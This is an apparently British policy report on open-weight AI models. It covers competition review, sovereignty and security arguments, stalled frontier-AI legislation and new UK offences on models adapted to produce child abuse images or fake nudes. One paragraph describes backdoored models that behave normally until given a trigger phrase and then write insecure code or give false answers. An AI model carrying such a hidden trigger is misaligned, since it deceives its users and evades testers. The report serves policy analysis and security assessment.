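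The CMA closed four of its five inquiries into AI partnerships before it changed chair, and the reasons it gave came from long-standing merger law, so the dates do not support blaming the steer for the lack of action. The steer may have mattered more for the follow-up work that the CMA did not do. In April 2024 the authority promised a paper on AI chips and a further update that autumn, according to SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models*. It joined the European Commission and two American agencies in a statement on competition in generative AI in July 2024, as JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) describes. But in September 2025 the CMA's timetable for the review still ended with the technical report of April 2024.

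The CMA's principles favour a mixture of open and closed models, but neither they nor its merger decisions and 2025 designations require any company to publish weights, keep publishing them or keep a licence unchanged. Existing law would make such a requirement difficult to impose. Only a dominant company can abuse its position, and one that gives its model away alongside several competitors probably is not dominant. Even a dominant firm can usually decide for itself whether to share its next product. A designated firm might face stricter conduct rules, but the CMA would have to show why the firm's power in search or phones justified a rule about model weights.

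### Who pays for open models

The simplest argument for open models is that they stop a few companies from controlling AI. One objection is that the same few companies still control the hardware. Any host can offer Kimi K3, so hosts have to compete on price and service, which is an improvement over a closed model sold only by its developer and chosen partners. But many hosts rent from large cloud companies or buy Nvidia's chips. Amazon's Bedrock platform offered open models from Meta and Mistral in 2024, and Amazon earned money when customers ran them. Publishing a model's weights moves some of the profit from its developer to the companies that run it.

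The CMA also objected in its technical report that many of the best open models came from the best-funded firms, so the open side of the market might still depend on large technology companies or their investors. Meta could afford to give models away because it earns its money from advertising and gains if AI becomes cheap. Meta also had an interest in how others read the CMA's principles. In September 2024 it began a programme with the consultancy Accenture to study them with British firms, and the findings were published as Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025). Fourteen months after the report appeared, Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark.

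Chinese developers have since reduced the dependence on Meta, and AISI chose models from two of them for its 2026 study of hacking. Customers now have several suppliers, which the CMA's diversity principle was meant to encourage. But these suppliers need investors who will pay for training runs whose results anyone can copy, and nobody has shown that hosting fees and paid services will cover the cost of each new generation of models.

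Free models can also make it harder for new developers to compete. A British company that trained its own general model would have to sell it against equally good models that are free to download. Open weights therefore protect AI customers, and firms that build products on AI, better than they protect companies trying to become major AI developers.

If a rule on dangerous models banned the publication of only the few most capable ones, businesses that sort reviews or summarise documents would keep nearly all the benefit of open competition, because older and smaller models would remain available. Customers who need the strongest models would lose out. The loss would grow if the threshold stayed fixed while closed models improved, because more ordinary work would come to rely on models above it. The government would need to revise the rule regularly to avoid protecting closed developers from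 competition.

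## Growth, security and sovereignty

The CMA valued open models as a source of competition, but ministers usually give other reasons for favouring or testing AI models. One is economic growth. They argue that AI can raise output, so British firms and public services should use it widely and sell it abroad. Another is national security. Criminals and hostile states will use powerful models, so the government needs to know what those models can do, and its own defence staff need good ones. A third is sovereignty, the wish to keep using AI even if a foreign company or government wants to cut Britain off.

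British documents tend to treat growth, security and sovereignty as one policy, though the three can conflict. For example, the UK government's February 2025 press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the renaming of AISI and an agreement between the new Sovereign AI unit and Anthropic, an American company that sells closed models.

| Reason | What open weights offer | What can count against them |
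|---|---|---|
| Growth | Firms can adapt a model cheaply and sell products built on it | The best closed models do some work better |
| National security | AISI can test the whole model; defence staff can run it offline | Criminals get the same file, and nobody can recall it |
| Sovereignty | A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer decides | The next version still comes from abroad |

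### What the Action Plan asked for

Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which ministers published on 13 January 2025. Most of its 50 recommendations concern growth. Clifford cited an estimate that wider use of AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, which came from a study of Google's impact on Britain by the consultancy Public First. He wanted more data centres, more skilled workers and much faster adoption of AI in public services.

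In the final part, on sovereignty, Clifford argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He thought that by 2030 national and economic security might depend on having British companies at the frontier, and that the market alone would not pay for a new challenger. He therefore proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies and help them get computing power, data and staff. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their technology.

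Clifford also recommended expanding publicly owned computing power for AI at least 20-fold by 2030. But he noted that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 10,000-fold in five years, and he expected similar growth by 2029. On his figures, public machines would fall about 500 times further behind what it takes to train a frontier model. Clifford was relying on private companies to build such models. Downloading an open-weight model would be a cheaper way to get a strong model under British control, but he did not discuss this.

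His three recommendations on open source concern software. He advised the government to support open-source tools that other organisations could adopt, publish its own code where possible, and share solutions through an online "AI Knowledge Hub". None of them covers whether a company should publish a powerful model's weights. A public body can also publish the code of an assistant that relies on a closed model.

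Clifford wanted the government to keep funding AISI's research and to explain quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He said any such regulation should above all preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. Since AISI's access to closed models depends on the companies' cooperation, this advice favours a law that the companies would accept.

### What ministers accepted and what they delivered

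Ministers replied the same day, agreeing to 47 of the recommendations in full and two in part. They answered the one on copyright by pointing to a consultation. In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), Keir Starmer wrote that some countries would export AI breakthroughs and others would have to buy them. According to the response, a small number of companies would have "outsized global influence", and Britain had a chance to secure a stake. In a statement to Parliament, ministers compared the planned sovereign AI team to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought vaccines during the pandemic.

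The UK government's detailed replies to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* were cautious about open source. Officials promised to publish code "whenever appropriate" and to open-source one or two public-sector tools as a quick win. They also promised a framework for deciding whether to build or buy AI, but left out Clifford's suggestion that the framework should support open-source solutions.

The government went further than Clifford on AISI. It said it would consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and that it intended to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one established by law. It gave spring 2025 as the date for these commitments.

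A year later, the UK government's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), reported that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions.

| Subject | What ministers reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public computing power | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, opened in July 2025; £2 billion committed to the twentyfold expansion |
| Data centres | Five "AI Growth Zones", with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs |
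| AISI | £240 million of funding, over 100 researchers, 30 frontier models tested |
| Sovereign AI | Up to £500 million for British AI companies |
| AISI as a statutory body | Nothing reported |
| Open-weight models | Nothing reported |

The government compiled the tally of 38 itself, measuring progress against the promises in its response. Many of those promises were to "explore" or "scope" something, which is easier than carrying out Clifford's recommendations.

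AISI therefore got the money Clifford wanted but not the legal status ministers had promised. The lack of legal status may not have mattered for growth, but for security it left AISI dependent on voluntary access, which it lost for 17 days in September 2026.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes. A new criminal misuse team would look for ways to stop abusers making child sexual abuse images with AI. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI.

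How much this changed AISI is open to dispute. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and in the written statement *AI Security Institute* he said the team had always focused on security. The institute's February 2024 plans partly support him, since they had already limited its work on misuse to weapons and cyberattacks. AISI also kept some of its wider research. The January 2026 update credits it with a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and its new funding covered "societal resilience".

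UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the subjects AISI works on. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses that can themselves threaten national security.

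After February 2025, AISI would no longer be concerned with bias, including in open models, unless it also created a security risk. Koshiyama had described one such bias, in open facial recognition software, to the Lords committee.

Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that he had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He told Parliament the same day that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise all models regardless of origin. He named no other country, but he probably had Chinese open-weight models in mind, because DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model a few weeks earlier.

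The instruction commits AISI to testing models but does not affect whether developers may publish them. It also gave AISI no new power over foreign companies. AISI could carry out the instruction most easily for open-weight models, and in 2026 it tested some from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would need the developer's help to test a closed Chinese model without its filters.

### The Paris declaration

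Three days before Kyle's speech in Munich, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, France and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission.

In the declaration's opening paragraph, the signatories said that their work rested on science, policy standards and "solutions", with a focus on open AI models that comply with each country's own rules. They also wanted to avoid market concentration. The condition on national rules left every country free to restrict open models at home, so signing would not have stopped Britain from doing so.

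The British government said it refused to sign the declaration because it provided too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Lord Vallance, then a minister, repeated both reasons in a written answer on Parallel Parliament two weeks later, as did Twycross (2025), a culture minister, in a letter to a Conservative peer that July. Neither mentioned open models. Ministers also said that they agreed with much of the declaration and had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cyber security.

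In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought refusing to sign put Britain's credibility on AI safety at risk. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision as a way to keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Trump administration.

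The official reasons are consistent with the renaming of AISI, since both put security first, but they are too general to show what ministers would have accepted instead. The refusal is poor evidence of hostility to open models, because the government never objected to the part of the text about them.

### Money and computing power for open-source AI

The first substantial scheme came in July 2025. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, to place experts in government for a year. According to the UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the fellows would use open models such as Meta's Llama to build tools for public services. The suggested projects included translating secret documents on government systems and building assistants for NHS staff that would keep working during a network failure. Kyle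 said the scheme would help develop "sovereign capabilities" in national security and critical infrastructure.

These projects use open weights in ways that would be difficult with a closed service. A hospital that has lost its internet connection cannot use a model that runs only on the developer's computers, and a government may not want to send secrets to those computers. Although open models raise security concerns, security can therefore also be a reason to use them.

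Both announcements of the fellowship's benefits also mentioned up to £45 billion in public sector productivity gains, but neither explained how much of that depends on the models being open.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, made the case for sovereignty more directly in *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent* (Kaplan, 2025), writing that open-source AI would let the government build tools without depending on "closed systems from overseas companies". Meta is itself an overseas company with an interest in that advice. The initiative's fellows started in January 2026, and in April Meta kept the weights of its new flagship model private. The fellows could keep using Llama or switch to another developer's open model, but Meta had shown that it could stop releasing the weights of new versions.

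Ministers did not commit to open models alone. On 27 January 2026, the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* named the first fellows and announced a partnership with Anthropic to build an assistant for job seekers.

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, launched the much larger Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Kendall said it would help British companies grow and compete, and would give the country "greater sovereign capability". According to its website, UK Sovereign AI offers investments of £1 million to £10 million and up to a million GPU-hours of computing (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of a specialist AI chip). The fund also offered grants for datasets and automated laboratories, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026).

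A company can meet Kendall's aims with a closed product as easily as with an open one. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reported in May that the first investments went to companies including Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing new learning algorithms, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines. Alphabet, Google's parent, founded Isomorphic, so British investment does not always mean independence from American companies.

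Two investments from November fit the security and sovereignty arguments better. The Cabinet Office announced backing for Fractile, which is developing AI chips in Bristol and London (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). It also reported an investment in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems (*Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026).

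Narayan announced support specifically for open-source developers in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* described three schemes:

- The Open Source AI Builder Fund provides £500,000 worth of public computing power, or 160,000 GPU-hours.
- The AI Builder Mentoring Scheme pairs the winners of a recent hackathon with experts from the government's own AI team.
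- The Open Source AI Dev Board brings together ten British developers under 30 for discussions with Narayan, who chairs it.

The Builder Fund is worth a thousandth of the Sovereign AI Fund. Split among 20 projects, its computing power would give each one eight chips for about six weeks. That is useful for adapting a model or running a public tool, but far too little to train a leading model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, more than 17 times the fund's total.

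In his speech, Narayan went further than the budget, saying that from the World Wide Web to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, Britain had "always chosen to open new technologies, not close them down". AlphaFold is a mixed example, since the company restricted the weights of its third version to non-commercial use. The web is a good precedent for the growth argument, because people built businesses on it without needing permission. It is less helpful on security, because Tim Berners-Lee was publishing a way to share documents, which did not raise the concern that it could plan a cyberattack.

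### Meta's estimate of the gains

Meta also paid for the most detailed economic case for open-source AI in Britain, Public First's *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source ai*, and Meta's policy director wrote the foreword. The report estimates that faster and wider adoption could add £40 billion to economic growth over the decade to 2035. Public First calls its findings independent, but given Meta's role, the report is best read as advocacy.

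The consultancy polled 541 senior decision-makers in British businesses in late 2025, and more than three-quarters said they would adopt an open-source AI tool made for their industry if one were available. The question was hypothetical, so firms could say yes without having seen the tool, paid for it or trained anyone to use it. The same poll found that only 27% of businesses expected to build AI into their core functions within two to three years.

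The report's recommendations include a tax credit for open-source developers costing £69 million a year, a £100 million fund to help small firms adopt open-source AI, and a national institute for open-source AI. Public First claims a return of more than 20 to 1 on the credit. A return that high raises the question of why investors have not already taken the opportunity. One possible reason is that the gains go to the software's users rather than its funders. That is a reasonable argument for a subsidy, but it makes the size of the return hard to check.

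Public First is more convincing when it compares government policies. France has backed Mistral and India treats open-source AI as national infrastructure, while Britain had no dedicated funding for it. The Builder Fund has since changed that only slightly. The report also recommended giving open-source developers preferential access to public computing power, which is roughly what the Builder Fund does. The similarity doesn't show that Meta's lobbying produced the scheme.

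Public First treats sovereignty mainly as the practical ability to use AI deeply and safely, rather than as ownership. This definition suits Meta, because a British firm that adapts Llama would count as more sovereign even though Meta decides whether to release another version. A stricter test is what would happen if a foreign government ordered a supplier to stop supplying the UK.

### When Washington suspended Fable 5

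In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. A British business that had built a service on the model would have had to switch to another one or shut the service down. Buying from several American developers would have helped, because the order applied to one model. It would help less against a broader order, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all under US jurisdiction.

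Nobody could have enforced such an order against weights already on a British company's own machines. This is the strongest sovereignty argument for open models, and it holds even if they are not as good as Fable 5. For a hospital that uses AI to summarise letters, having a model that keeps working matters more than having the best one available.

The protection depends on where the model runs, though.

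| Question | Closed American model | Open weights on a foreign company's cloud | Open weights on British-owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the service? | The developer or its government | The cloud company or its government | The owner or the British government |
| Whose computers process the data? | The developer's or its cloud partner's | The cloud company's | The owner's |
| Who decides whether there is a next version? | The developer | The model's developer | The model's developer |

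Many British organisations would fall into the middle column because they rent computing from Amazon or Microsoft, American companies that own their data centres in Britain. Clifford's Action Plan counted privately owned data centres in Britain as "domestic" computing. These data centres bring jobs and investment, but they may still be subject to foreign orders.

The government could afford to run an open-weight model as a fallback. On RUSI's figures, renting the hardware for a leading model would cost about £370,000 to £410,000 a year, less than the Sovereign AI Fund's smallest investment. Buying the hardware would become cheaper than renting it after about seven or eight months, excluding electricity and staff. One system could keep an essential service running while officials arranged something larger, but it could not serve the whole country.

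Open-weight models are weakest as a fallback for defending networks against cyberattacks, where being several months behind the best model may matter most. For that purpose, access to the latest American models is worth more to Britain than any model it could download, which gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. The best supplier for national security can therefore differ from the best supplier for sovereignty.

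The Fable 5 case also supports the argument against open release. Balston cites it as an example of a safety advantage of closed models, because their developers can withdraw them as a last resort. A government that values sovereignty wants a model that nobody abroad can switch off, but a criminal group with the same file would benefit from this too.

The suspension shows that the risk of interruption is real, which was harder to argue when Clifford wrote his plan. It does not show that American models are too unreliable to use. Anthropic released newer versions of Fable that autumn, and many companies would accept a rare interruption in exchange for a better model.

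### Chinese weights on British machines

In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, so a British organisation that downloads one to avoid depending on America may seem to be trading one dependence for another. According to DW, JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned more broadly at the Paris summit that partnering with authoritarian states for cheap options meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wanted to seize the nation's information infrastructure.

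The warning applies much more to a hosted service than to downloaded weights. A company that sends its documents to a chatbot run from China shares them with the operator and relies on it to keep the service running. If the company instead downloads Kimi K3 and runs it offline, Moonshot cannot see the documents or switch the model off, even if the Chinese government orders it to. In this respect, Chinese open weights give a British user more independence than an American closed model does.

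Some risks come with the model file itself. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it is given a particular phrase, and then write insecure code or give false answers. A tester who doesn't know the phrase may never trigger this behaviour, even with the whole file to examine. For most businesses this is a reason to limit what the model can access and to check its work. For a defence department it may be a reason to refuse the model altogether. Political censorship is another risk, but it is easier to detect, and it matters more in a tool for schools than in one that sorts invoices.

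British buyers can also choose strong open models from Mistral in France, or the smaller open models that OpenAI and Google publish alongside their closed ones. An American order cannot remove those weights once someone in Britain has downloaded them, just as a Chinese order cannot remove downloaded copies of Kimi K3. Buyers who choose these models over the best Chinese ones may have to accept a weaker model in return for a developer they trust more.

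Whichever open models Britain downloads, it depends on their developers to make newer ones. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and their competitors stopped publishing models, the copies in Britain would gradually go out of date. Britain could avoid that only by training strong open models itself or by sharing the cost with allies. The Sovereign AI Fund's largest standard investment, £10 million, is less than a seventh of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The chips would probably be American, at least until Fractile or another British company can supply an alternative.

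## Laws promised and laws in force

By early December 2026 no British government had proposed a limit on publishing model weights. Conservative ministers came closest in February 2024, when they asked whether some capabilities should trigger controls on open release. Labour ministers promised and worked on a law on the most powerful models, but never published a draft. Parliament passed narrow bans on models made to produce child abuse images and on tools made to produce fake nudes.

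| Document | Place on the scale of authority | What it would do about published weights |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, March 2023 | Government proposal | Nothing; it would regulate uses of AI |
| Consultation response, February 2024 | Government proposal, but only a question on this point | Ministers asked whether to control open release |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Company promises, announced by ministers | Signatories would hold back a model they judged too dangerous |
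| Labour manifesto, June 2024 | None; a party's promise | Nothing specific |
| King's Speech, July 2024 | Government proposal | Nothing specific |
| Reply to the AI action plan, January 2025 | Government proposal | Nothing specific; ministers promised to consult on a law |
| AI bill, 2024 onwards | None; ministers never published it | Unknown |
| Crime and Policing Act, April 2026 | Law, partly in force | Bans models made or adapted for certain sexual images |

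### A question in February 2024

On 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords committee reported, the UK government replied to the consultation on its 2023 white paper. Ministers kept the plan to regulate AI by its use but conceded that this approach suited the most capable general-purpose models poorly, partly because no single regulator covers the companies that build them.

In one hypothetical case, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, and the tool discriminates against a candidate because a foreign company trained the underlying model on biased employment records. The law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, occasionally the supplier, and rarely the foreign company. If the supplier had downloaded an open-weight model, the foreign company might not know that the supplier existed.

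Ministers made a case for binding duties on the few companies that build the most powerful general models. They suggested choosing which models to cover by the computing power used in training and by scores on tests of risky abilities, with thresholds that would change as the technology advanced. Developers above the thresholds might have to disclose information about their training data, meet risk management standards, or act against misuse.

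Ministers dealt with open release in a single paragraph. They wrote that it had been beneficial overall and that they were "committed to defending the value of openness". They also saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing before deployment, including for models that a developer might release openly, and wrote that the results could "inform the deployment options available for a model". This probably means that a bad enough result could limit how a developer releases its model, most obviously by ruling out publishing the weights, but ministers did not say so explicitly. They promised to work with open-source developers on targeted options that would do as little damage as possible to valuable open work.

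A list of ten topics for later work includes the question "Should certain capabilities trigger controls on open release?" Ministers also asked what harm such controls would do, how to set the thresholds and what the controls might be. The paper ranks high in authority because ministers laid it before Parliament, but a question in it is not a rule. The question shows that the government considered controls on open release and had not ruled them out.

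Ministers also set conditions for passing any law. They would have to find that existing safeguards were inadequate and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises. Any law would have to be a targeted remedy, and ministers would have to be confident that it would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

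For open weights, the condition about voluntary promises was arguably met, since Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies. The last condition is much harder to meet, because a British ban on publishing weights would bind British developers, who were not publishing the strongest models, while anyone in Britain could still download the foreign ones. A government that followed these conditions could conclude that open release was dangerous and still never legislate against it.

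In a less noticed passage on legal responsibility, ministers also said in the response that they might eventually need to consider the role of cloud hosting companies. This approach might have been more practical, because a duty on hosts would affect most users of large open-weight models without regulating the decision to publish them.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley. Sixteen companies signed, and a few more joined later. Each promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below that point. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. The signatories were to publish their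 safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline.

Meta, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi all signed, and all had published model weights. The commitments do not forbid this. Signatories promised to protect unreleased weights, which implies that some companies will release others. But publishing weights is a form of deployment, so a signatory must first judge that the risk will stay tolerable even after users have altered the model.

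In a framework published in February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack until it had reduced the risk. In the most serious cases, it would stop developing the model. Meta, then known for its open models, had written down a condition for withholding weights, which no British government had done. But Meta also judges whether a model meets the condition and can rewrite it.

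The commitments require little. Zhipu (Z.ai), one of the sixteen original signatories, did not necessarily break its promise by releasing GLM-5.3, despite the model's hacking ability, because each signatory decides how much hacking ability is intolerable. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the other Chinese developers whose models AISI tested that year, were not original signatories.

The government's announcement was a ministerial statement, and the commitments have no legal force. They are useful to British officials mainly as a standard for holding a company to account in public. That works better for a company that sells to British customers than for one that only posts model files online.

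### The bill that ministers never published

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and ministers brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026 through *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. No bill to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models has reached Parliament.

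The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 made a weaker commitment than the manifesto. The King said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but ministers listed no AI bill among those they planned to introduce that session. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would follow in 2025, making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and giving AISI more independence from ministers. In January 2025 the government promised to consult on the legislation.

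In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. That session opened with another King's Speech in 2026, but by October, as Rough noted, ministers had still not introduced the law.

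In the most recent account of the bill's contents, the Guardian reported in September 2026 that ministers had explored making companies submit models for testing before launch, but that the work had lapsed. Such a requirement fits what Kyle had said in 2024 and would have filled the gap that AISI's loss of access exposed in September 2026.

It is not publicly known how the bill would have treated open models. A duty to submit a model for testing would limit publication only if someone could act on a bad result, and the reports do not establish whether ministers planned a power to stop a release. It is also not known whether the bill would have treated posting a model file as a launch, or covered a foreign company with no business in Britain. Officials may not have settled these points.

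The developers a law would need to reach had also changed by the time the bill stalled. In mid-2024 a law on a "handful of companies" could plausibly have covered nearly every developer near the frontier, including Meta, then the leading publisher of open weights. By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and a short British bill could hardly have bound their developers. The bill was not a proposal to restrict open release, but that does not mean Labour had decided to leave open models alone.

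### Reasons for not reviving it

In September 2026 the government rejected a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, ministers reasoned that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if others were developing similar systems abroad. This argument is strongest for open weights, but it concerns action after release and does not address whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing.

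On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This wording does not rule out any measure, including a limit on weights, or commit ministers to one. Narayan also told Byrne that he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, but had published an article on the subject in the Times.

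At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a prohibition on training.

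Even if Narayan were right about training, the argument would not apply to models that others train abroad and publish. The closest test of this point in court concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open-weight image model. Getty Images, a photograph agency, claimed that Stability copied its pictures to train the model, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's claim that the model itself was an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures. Getty sought to appeal. Under the High Court's reasoning, copyright gives little ground for keeping a foreign-trained open model out of Britain.

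In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for stronger safeguards on irreversible release. But weeks later the Business Secretary rejected a UK-only AI law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

### The models that Parliament banned

Meanwhile, criminals had begun retraining general image models on child abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. British law already banned the images but not the models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May 2026, gives figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which the factsheet reports as a rise of 26,385%, implying 13 the year before. The charity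 also found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Before the bill appeared, PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models* reported that ministers were considering an offence for technology firms that enable people to create such images. The offence they chose instead targets people who alter models, and the factsheet says it "will not criminalise AI developers".

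The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and ministers are bringing it into force in stages, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply something made or adapted for that use. Neighbouring sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of weights clearly qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years.

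People charged with possessing or supplying such a model have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. Someone who received a model unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time also has a defence. The operator of a website that stores users' files commits no offence if they do not know that one of the files is such a model and remove it promptly once they find out. By August 2026 ministers had not brought section 72 into force.

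The offence covering "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, has been in force since 29 June 2026. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years.

The two offences differ in ways that matter for open models.

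| | Child abuse image models | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed, but not in force by August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Is possession a crime? | Yes | No |
| How a court identifies the use | "Made or adapted" for creating the images, with no further test | What a reasonable person would think, given all the circumstances |
| Main defence for a supplier | Did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the thing was | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |

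The ban on possession partly makes up for the fact that released models cannot be recalled, because police will be able to arrest someone for keeping a copy once section 72 takes effect. The duty to remove a file after learning what it is amounts to a narrow takedown rule for weights. Websites can already face prosecution if they knowingly leave a nudification model online. Both offences also apply to British nationals and companies that commit them abroad, though a foreign seller with no connection to Britain would be much harder to prosecute.

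### The defence for authorised testing

Testing whether an image model will produce child abuse images may require asking it to, and under these laws the tester commits a crime if it does. In November 2025, Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were therefore legally blocked from testing their models, or risked prosecution if they tried. Developers could not tell when safeguards failed or check that a repair worked.

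The government's original bill included a power to authorise tests only for child abuse images. Ministers widened it to cover extreme pornography, intimate images shared or created without consent, and advice on grooming children. A minister told the Lords that the Secretary of State would authorise testers under rigorous conditions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The testing defence could help a company find weaknesses in its models and design out harmful outputs.

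Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create the defence by regulation. An authorised person could test whether someone made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material, or whether the technology can be used to produce it. The second kind of test measures capability and could apply to any general model. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation, and make it a crime to break the conditions. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers get the defence only when ministers make the regulations and Parliament approves them.

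AISI is likely to need an authorisation. The Act gives staff of MI5, MI6, GCHQ and Ofcom a defence to the offence on child abuse image models when they are doing their official work. It does not name AISI, which has had a criminal misuse team working on such images since 2025. Without an authorisation, the team would have to rely on the general defence for work to prevent or investigate crime.

The testing defence can cover only the offences listed in section 112, which do not include the nudification offence. This matters little to someone testing an existing tool, because possessing one is not a crime and the list covers creating the test images. It may matter more for open-weight models, because thorough testers retrain them to see how easily the safeguards can be removed, and a tester who removes them may have adapted the model into a nudification tool. The tester could argue that they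 were preventing crime or had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse, but that would be a defence at trial rather than permission granted beforehand. Ministers can add the offence to the list by regulation.

### When a user alters a general model

These offences are hard to apply to a general image model with published weights. Suppose a company releases one that can draw landscapes, advertisements and people, with safeguards against sexual images. Others then alter it and pass it on. The table shows how the wording of each offence would apply to the people involved if section 72 were in force.

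| Person | Offence on child abuse image models | Nudification offence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the general model | Probably none | Probably none |
| An offender retrains it on abuse images | Yes, for adapting it | Only if it also serves as a nudification tool |
| Someone else downloads the offender's version | Yes, unless a defence applies | None for possession |
| A seller turns the model into an app for undressing people in photographs | Only if also made or adapted for images of children | Yes, unless the seller took all reasonable steps against use without consent |
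| A hobbyist removes every safeguard and publishes the result as "uncensored" | Unclear | Unclear |

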